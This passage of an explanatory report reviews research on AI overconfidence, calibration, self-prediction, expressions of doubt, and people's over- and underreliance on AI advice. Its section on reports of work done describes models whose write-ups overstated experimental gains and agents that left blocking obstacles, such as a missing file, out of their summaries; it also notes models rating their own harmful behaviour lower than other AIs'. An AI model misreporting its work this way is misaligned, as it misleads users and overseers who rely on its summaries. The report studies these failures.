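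A second experiment tested how overconfidence affects profit. A model saw nine job offers in turn, earning $1 for each accepted job it completed and losing $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as it failed more jobs, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose.

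From the start, Sonnet 3.5 probably had useful information about which jobs were feasible, but it could not benefit from it while it accepted nearly every job. Its ability to tell feasible jobs from infeasible ones had not improved. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates of success, so the estimates were the main problem. Even after failing half of these jobs, every model estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

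Barkan and colleagues tested whether AI agents get better at predicting their own success as they work. On 499 software repairs, they asked ten models to forecast their chance of success again after every step, such as opening a file or running a test. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would fail, so their forecasts distinguished the two better at first, but later worse than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

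Several Sonnet models were much better at telling their successes from their failures when they reviewed the work they had submitted. Designers who want to show users a confidence estimate might therefore get a better one by requesting it after the work is finished than halfway through. Newer models have since replaced the most recent ones in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures may not describe the agents people use now.

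### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A model can forecast its own results fairly well without any self-knowledge if it has learned which problems are hard for AI systems in general. Barkan and colleagues' scores do not show whether a model's forecasts draw on self-knowledge or only on this general knowledge.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar measured how twelve model configurations behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own rates. The evaluations covered capability, bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, among other things. The test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and the models had to predict this rate for different academic subjects. For one subject, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never give way, and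 it predicted the same for a capable AI assistant in general.

The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation. The last column covers only the capability evaluation.

| Basis for the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
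| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Other models' self-descriptions predicted its behaviour better than its own did. Self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no more accurate than those from smaller models in the study.

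The capability column matters most for someone deciding whether to rely on a system. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in it was specific to a particular model, because models largely do badly on the same subjects. General knowledge about AI would therefore have been enough for a good forecast, but models asked from a description alone gave almost useless forecasts. If the woman asks her chatbot whether it is good at drug interactions, she will probably learn less from its answer than from published test results for other chatbots.

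The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A company may therefore get a more candid account of a model's weaknesses by asking it how AI agents behave rather than how it behaves itself.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a broader set of tests. The people answered only 153 of the benchmark's 14,381 questions. On those, the best model's overall score was 66.8, just above the 66.7 average of the engineers, the strongest human group. But most models scored well below people on self-awareness and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). In one test, a model answers a hard science question and is then asked whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. It scores a point if it says yes and its answer was right, or if it says no and its answer was wrong.

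A model can get a high score without recognising any of its limits. If it gets 90 of 100 questions right and always says yes, it scores 90. A model that gets 50 right, says yes to 35 of those and says no to 40 of the 50 it got wrong scores only 75, but its yes and no responses would be far more useful to someone deciding what to check. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025.

### Expressions of doubt

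A model may use phrases such as "probably" or "it is possible that" differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases from psychological research, with the probabilities that people attach to them, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions using these phrases, and checked whether these probabilities predicted which answers were wrong.

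The phrases predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. The models also tended to use words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do. A reader who takes "possible" in the ordinary sense would therefore doubt the answer too much and could rely on it too little.

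Duan and colleagues address this by learning a separate value for each phrase from how often a model is right when it uses that phrase. If a model's "possible" answers were right 80% of the time, "possible" would count as roughly 80%. Software can use the corrected values to decide which answers to send for review, but a user still sees the word "possible" without the conversion table. To help users, a designer would have to make the model choose phrases whose meaning to readers matches how often the model is right. The results also come from older models that had been given a list of phrases, and models may express doubt differently in an ordinary chat.

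General warnings have become rare in AI answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on the same medical questions and images, and counted the answers that carried a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the system is not a doctor. For written questions, the share fell from 26.3% among models from 2022 to 0.97% among those from 2025. For images such as X-rays, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

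The models became more accurate over those years, so some decline may have been reasonable. The decline would also matter less if models had begun to state specific doubts instead, such as "I don't know how well your kidneys work", but a count of disclaimers doesn't measure this. Still, the decline means users can't rely on a medical answer to include a reminder that it came from an AI.

### Reports of work done

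When an agent runs experiments or edits files, its user often reads only the final summary. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results.

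Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it measured the gains itself, which someone who delegates a job for lack of time or skill usually can't do. A test of two models on one very difficult problem can't show how common such overclaims are, but both were among the strongest public models in the summer of 2026, so greater ability had evidently not removed the problem.

A report can also mislead by omission. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an agent must compare this year's sales with last year's but cannot find last year's file. If it summarizes this year's sales without mentioning the missing file, every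 sentence might be true, but a manager would assume that the agent had made the comparison.

Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. How completely a model reports its work can therefore depend on the product built around it, so tests of the model alone may not predict what users see. A product could also compare the summary with the log of the agent's actions and list every failed step, so that users wouldn't have to rely on the model to report its failures.

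### Right once, wrong the next time

Claims about what an AI system can do usually treat ability as all or nothing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slight variations of the question.

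Most benchmarks measure a single try, and some are more lenient, giving credit if any of several attempts succeeds. The stricter score, which requires every attempt to succeed, distinguishes models that score the same on a single try. A model that always fails the same 3 questions in 100 would score 97% however often the test was repeated. If a model instead had a 3% chance of failing any question on any attempt, its chance of getting a question right five times in a row would be 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The large drop that Kelly and colleagues found means that many errors appear on some attempts or wordings but not on others.

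Errors of this sort are hard for a user to learn. The woman could test a chatbot with a question to which she knows the answer, see that it is right and reasonably conclude that it can handle such questions. It might then fail a slightly different one. (Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers in the benchmark involved visual perception, so purely written advice may be steadier than the overall figure suggests.)

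However, when a system's errors are unstable, it can look for them by answering the same question several times and treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. Duan and colleagues describe such methods as potentially more robust than those that use the model's internal probabilities, but slow and computationally demanding. These methods also miss any error that the model repeats every time.

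### How scoring encourages guessing

Models overclaim partly because of how developers train and grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than an honest abstention earns.

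Their remedy is to set a confidence threshold, *t*, and tell the model about it. A right answer still earns 1 and abstention 0, but an error now costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model loses on average by guessing below the threshold.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75% confidence the expected score is 0, and at 90% it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

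The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 30. The second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Ordinary scoring puts the second ahead by 76 to 70. With the threshold at 0.75, the second loses 72 points for its 24 errors, so it scores 4 and the first scores 70.

No single threshold suits every user, though. The woman on warfarin should be reassured only when the model is about 99% certain, because a wrong reassurance would harm her 100 times as much as a right one would help. A model that had learned a threshold of 0.75 would treat the harm as only three times the benefit, so it would reassure her at 80% confidence. It would serve her better if it also told her how sure it was.

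Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this. The model gives an answer and a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term penalises the distance between the stated confidence and the result. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 100% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it always states 60%, the average penalty falls to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the average reward rises to 0.36, the highest for any stated confidence.

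The reward also needs its first term, because with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, an honest model that is right with probability *p* earns *p*² on average, so it earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The squared term also rewards discrimination. A calibrated system that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an average penalty of 0.16. Another calibrated system with the same accuracy states 95% confidence on four fifths of its answers and 20% on the rest. Its average penalty is 0.07.

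Damani and colleagues found that this reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on types of question outside the training data. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. This is good evidence that overconfidence comes partly from training, which developers can change. But the method needs questions whose answers a computer or a person can mark, and much personal advice has no such answers. *The Polite Liar* argues that where companies train on people's ratings instead, the raters may prefer a confident answer.

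A developer could also try to teach a model facts about itself. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that this could improve the models' predictions of that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. The gains also did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids part of this problem because it compares each stated confidence with an answer the model has just given.

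### Developers' rules and how well models follow them

The largest developers have written rules about how their models should state confidence. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", and to avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. A model can break this rule in two ways. Its confidence may not match the evidence, which Barkan and colleagues measured, or its words may not match its confidence, which is closer to what Duan and colleagues studied. Askell and Carlsmith also count deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, so hedging every claim would not satisfy them.

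OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave more detailed instructions. A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when an error could be serious. By default it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only when asked. These phrases make answers easier to read, but models and people may understand them differently.

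In one of OpenAI's examples, a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the pill's name. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen or replying only "I can't answer that" breaks the guideline. In another example, the user asks a hard mathematics problem. A confident wrong solution and the reply "This question is too hard for me" are both violations, while trying several approaches and admitting failure is only a minor fault.

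OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge or decline to answer depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. The model should then answer confidently when it is more than about 91% sure, hedge between about 56% and 91%, and decline below that. If a confident wrong answer were worth −20 points instead of −3, the model should answer confidently only above about 99%. The instruction to consider the stakes likewise favors more hedging when errors are worse, but it leaves the model to decide the numbers.

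OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec at least twice. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, it reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that conceals a missing file would not be truthful about what it does. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

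In March 2026, OpenAI measured how closely its models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 test prompts with help from AI models, covering 225 points in an earlier version of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%.

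These scores cover the whole document, including matters such as tone and obedience to instructions. Guo and Wolfe report no separate score for expressing uncertainty, and one would be rough because there were fewer than three prompts per point on average. They advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often people ask such things.

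More prompts of the same kind would not be enough to test calibration. A grader can see that "I think it is safe" contains a hedge, but cannot tell from one response whether the model is right 60% or 99% of the time when it uses those words. To measure this, OpenAI would have to collect hundreds of answers containing that phrase and count the errors, as Duan and colleagues did with older models. It could then publish the counts for each new model, along with how readers interpret the same phrases.

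## Experiments on following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Researchers study how people use AI advice by controlling how good the advice is. In some experiments, they make the AI wrong and count how many people follow it. In others, they give people an adviser at least as good as they are and measure how much of its advice they use. Researchers usually find overreliance when the advice is wrong and underreliance when it is good. These findings are compatible because each design can detect only one of the two errors.

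### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants could consult an AI system. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and the researchers counted both as abstentions. They picked details that people rarely mention online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

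In Study 1a, participants consulted the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, anyone who asked for advice saw a wrong answer that the researchers had recorded. In Study 4, a recorded wrong answer appeared beside every question, whether participants wanted it or not. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

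| Study | Paid for accuracy | Abstained, without AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
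| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated abstention among unpaid participants. In Study 2, it also raised their average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though the share of questions they got right fell from 28% to 10%. Abstentions fell from 17% to 1%, and wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Slightly under half of the extra wrong answers therefore replaced abstentions, and the rest replaced right answers. Some people must have known the colour of the uniform, or would have guessed it, but gave the AI's answer instead.

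Under the payment rule, participants should abstain when they are less than 50% sure of an answer. In Study 2, paid participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and got more answers right, but they did not abstain significantly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people forgot the rule because they had seen it only once, so Study 3 repeated it with every question. Abstention then rose from 2% to 8% among people with the AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it. At these rates, a paid participant lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it, so both groups would have done better to abstain on every question.

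When participants in Study 4 received advice they had not asked for, abstention fell about as much as in Study 3. An AI system can therefore mislead people who have not sought its help, which matters because search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default.

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in right answers shows that people gave up good judgments of their own for bad ones. If the AI had been reliable, any loss of independent judgment would have been hard to distinguish from sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the fall in abstention cannot be sensible delegation. This seems too strong, because the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI answer wrongly. If chatbots had usually given them right answers before, they had some reason to expect right answers again. Their confidence of 76 would have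 been about right for an AI that is correct three times out of four. They misjudged where this system stopped being reliable, and nothing on the screen marked that limit.

A fall in abstention is also not bad in itself. Someone who has just consulted a good encyclopedia should say "I don't know" less often than someone who has not. Much of the fall would be welcome if the AI were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether abstention falls as far under that condition.

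Questions chosen in this way also can't show how often people end up with wrong answers in ordinary use. The researchers tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others. People may also take less care over a film question worth 10 cents than the woman on warfarin would take over a pill.

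### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI was right to measure what people gained and lost from it. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

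In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they showed only a little ability to tell the two apart.

About half the advice was wrong, but access to the chatbot still raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. If people relied on the chatbot in the same way whatever its overall accuracy, access would help on average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. But their confidence rose by 12 points, more than their accuracy did, and people who happened to receive more wrong advice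 were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, delegating part of a task while still thinking about the whole. An accountant is offloading when she lets a spreadsheet add up a column and then notices that the total is implausible. It would be surrender if she copied the total into a tax return without looking at it.

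Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender is cruder than this definition. Across the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, which they counted as surrender. In another 20% of cases, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected its answer but were still wrong. However, the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that tempt people even without a chatbot, so the surrender figure includes people who would have said "10 cents" on their own. It also includes people who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. None of these figures include cases where people accepted a right answer without thinking.

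Surrender also differs from sensible delegation, in which a person has good reason to rely on the AI without checking. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred, and such people would be slow to stop if the system got worse.

Time pressure lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Among people who consulted it at least twice, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced the share they solved from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. In a third experiment, participants were better at telling right advice from wrong when they earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They still accepted most of the wrong answers they requested from the chatbot, but they rejected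 42% of them, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%).

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to do so. These results all come from logic puzzles. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw cautions that the experiments do not show how people use AI in everyday life.

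### Learning that an adviser is bad

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of the two helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which was about a question the student had been unsure of, it always disagreed with the student.

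Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their reliance. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the AI's answer if it had been right in all four earlier ones, compared with 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, even though these students rated the unreliable AI as wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one.

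In the study by Jones and colleagues, reliance on the AI began high and fell only when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected people to distrust the AI at first and gradually gain confidence in it. Payment alone had a modest effect on the film questions, so feedback may explain much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. However, the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

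People usually get much poorer feedback on advice than these students did. If a chatbot tells the woman that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together and she takes both without bleeding, she may conclude that the answer was right, when she was only lucky. On the other hand, Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. An ordinary chatbot that gives wrong advice by mistake might argue for it less forcefully.

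### When users and chatbots misunderstand each other

People can also get poor results from a chatbot that can give the right answer. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than those who used their usual methods, such as a search engine or their own judgment, even though the models did well on standard tests without human users.

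One of the three kinds of problem Bean and colleagues found was that users often did not know what information the model needed. If a woman who takes warfarin asks whether ibuprofen would help her back pain but doesn't mention the warfarin, a chatbot can answer correctly and still put her in danger. A model that asked what else she was taking might prevent this, but one that simply had more medical knowledge would not necessarily do so.

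The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions. This is a fault in the models, because two people with the same illness should not get different advice just because they worded their questions differently.

Finally, the models often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. This can lead to overreliance if users follow the bad recommendations, or underreliance if they ignore the good ones.

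The trial's main result combines all these problems, so it cannot show how many wrong decisions each one caused. The participants also worked from written scenarios. People with a real headache know more about it than a scenario includes, but they may be too ill or frightened to describe it well.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the advice was unaltered. For the others, it contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

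Doctors who received unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases. If the two groups did equally well on the rest, accuracy was about 29 percentage points lower on the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how much worse the doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Some of the difference may be the benefit of good advice that the second group missed.

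*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms. They believed the suggested ratings came from an AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so experience gave only some protection. Hospitals would be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice.

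### Good advice ignored

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians trained in family, internal or emergency medicine, who used conventional diagnostic resources with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed most of the possible improvement. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, but others may have asked the model poor questions, which would be a breakdown like those Bean and colleagues found.

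Psychologists knew about underreliance on advice long before chatbots. Experiments on the weight of advice measure how far a person moves from her own estimate towards an adviser's. If the two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, she should move halfway. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved 37% of the way when they had no particular information on the adviser's quality. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality, so even advisers who seemed good moved them slightly less than halfway.

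In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) investigated why people waste good advice. Their 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, judged which way some of the dots were moving together, and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence and made a final decision. Each participant worked with seven advisers, including one that was more accurate than the participant and one that was equally accurate but whose stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

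For each decision, the researchers calculated the best possible answer from the participant's and adviser's judgments, confidence ratings and known abilities. Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and advice generally improved their accuracy, but they fell well short of this benchmark. One reason was an egocentric bias, which led them to give too much weight to their own judgment and confidence. They also failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to particular decisions. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) compares this to admitting that an adviser usually knows more, but too often making an exception for the case at hand.

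In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, and the errors persisted. This is evidence against the hypothesis that honest claims lead to better reliance, because participants had accurate information and still used it poorly. The errors were especially large with the best advisers. But the advisers showed only a line and a confidence rating, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that explains itself.

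### What decides which error people make

People made opposite errors in two experiments where the AI was right about half the time. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who consulted the chatbot about a puzzle accepted 80% of its wrong answers. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who received advice without explanations kept their own wrong answer in 70% of the cases where the AI was right. They had to answer before seeing any advice, whereas the puzzle solvers chose when to ask the chatbot, could do so immediately, and received an explanation.

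People are much less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are confident in their own, though many still do. When Jones and colleagues chose a question on which students had been only 23% confident, and gave no feedback, about nine in ten adopted the AI's answer. In a later experiment, they chose a question that each student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The AI argued for the wrong answer and persuaded 38% to 48% of the students who received no feedback.

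Knowledge also helps people judge the advice itself. Students' first conversation with the AI was about a question they had answered confidently. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, where they most needed advice, right and wrong arguments were about equally persuasive.

Reasons make advice more persuasive, whether or not it is right. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students either to have a conversation with an AI or to see a single message from it that named an answer. The AI was wrong in both cases, but it persuaded 42% of the students who had a conversation and 17% of those who saw the message. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives one possible explanation for why people discount advice: they know the reasons for their own opinion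 but not the adviser's. A chatbot gives its reasons immediately, which may make people less likely to ignore good advice but more likely to follow wrong advice.

People who answer before seeing advice should be less likely to change their answer, because people tend to adjust too little from a starting point. This may partly explain why people underused advice in the dot experiment but deferred to it on the film questions, where they could see the AI's answer before writing their own. But the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first, and most switched when they were unsure. The experiment on predicting re-arrests varied whether people answered before or after seeing advice, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Answering first probably protects people from wrong advice only if they have some confidence in their answer.

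Difficulty matters most when it makes advice hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with its errors more often. The woman on warfarin cannot work out a drug interaction by reasoning alone, has no first answer to defend and receives a fluent explanation, so she is more likely to follow a wrong answer than to reject a right one. A pharmacist asking the same chatbot would have her own opinion and reasons for it, so she would be better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes but also more likely to dismiss it when it corrected hers.

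## Experiments on how an AI states its confidence

Researchers can keep an AI system's advice the same and change only how confident it sounds, so any difference in people's decisions must come from the wording. These experiments are the most direct test of whether people judge better when to rely on a system if it doesn't overclaim.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty,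 but it seems…".

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% (by coincidence) | 74% | 78% | 65% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, agreement with it fell by 6 percentage points and accuracy rose by 9. Nearly all the gain came on questions that the AI got wrong, where the expressed doubt offset a little under half the harm from the AI's answers. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The two wordings also did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that first-person wording works better is only suggestive.

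Kim and colleagues placed expressions of doubt at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Even a misplaced hedge can therefore help by reminding users to check, if they have a good way to do so.

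People also interpreted the two wordings somewhat differently. When asked why the system had expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. If the woman on warfarin reads "I'm not sure", she may think that a pharmacist would know, whereas "There is uncertainty" could suggest to her that nobody knows.

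### What people infer from wording, length and silence

Most chatbot answers don't state how confident the model is, so readers have to guess how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these guesses with the models' confidence. In two experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that every answer was right, one at a time. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from internal probabilities that readers never saw.

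The study measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The explanations conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt.

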